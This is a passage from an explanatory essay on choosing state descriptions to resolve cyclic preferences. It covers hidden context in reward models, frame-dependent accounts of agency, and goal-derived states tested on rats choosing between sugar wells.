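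Adding a variable to the states resolves a conflict only when the variable separates the cases that produce the conflict. Among the nine answers, the conflict comes from mixing good and bad answers of the same style, so distinguishing the answers resolves it. With A, B and C, the conflict comes from mixing people with different rankings, so more detail about the answers won't help. Adding each person's group to the states does, because each group has a ranking without cycles. The group is hidden context for an ordinary reward model. Like extra detail about A, B and C, recording the academic's money did not break her cycle of contracts.

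A modeller who finds a cycle in preferences can't tell from the cycle alone whether to make the description finer or coarser. She can test a candidate variable by splitting the data by it. If the conflict disappears within each part, and again in new data, she has found a useful distinction. She needs the new data because a description that gives every comparison its own state also removes all conflict.

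### Is any description privileged?

If the choice depends on so many things, perhaps no description is the right one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view about agents in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account in which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices made by whoever is studying the system.

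- The boundary can often go in several places. An observer of a learning program can count its pseudo-random number generator as part of the agent or as part of the environment.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in her causal model.
- Any system with outputs has some goal that fits what it does. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
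- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they leave open how to choose a frame. As one possibility, they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and suggest turning it into a principle that selects frames by how well they predict or explain. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. It gives reasons to think that a claim about agency needs a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. The description of the thermostat's goal fits perfectly, but someone who wants to know how the thermostat will respond to a cold night learns from it only that its output never changes.

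In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) derive states from goals. A hungry person sorts objects by whether she can eat them, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they produce heat. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation on probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions belong to the same state exactly when they are equally good for the goal. This reverses the usual order, in which a modeller fixes the states and then looks for preferences among them. The definition requires ties to be transitive, since otherwise the distributions would not fall into separate classes.

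They applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar solution. They assumed that a rat gives some weight to larger amounts, shorter delays, and one side over the other. For each rat, they found the weights that gave its actual record the highest score. The weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight for side was not.

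This procedure still depends on the observer's choices. Amir and colleagues selected the three features in advance, and they acknowledge that their theory takes the possible observations and actions as given. States based on a goal can also omit what an agent needs for its next decision. Suppose two gamblers have won the same number of times, one mostly on the left lever of a machine and the other mostly on the right. If only the number of wins matters to them, their experiences are equally good, but they have different evidence about which lever to pull next. Amir and colleagues accept that their states lose information and may lack the Markov property.

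We can choose a description based on prediction or purpose, but only after deciding what to predict or what the purpose is. In chess, the coarsest description sufficient for the rules may differ from the coarsest one sufficient for a particular player.
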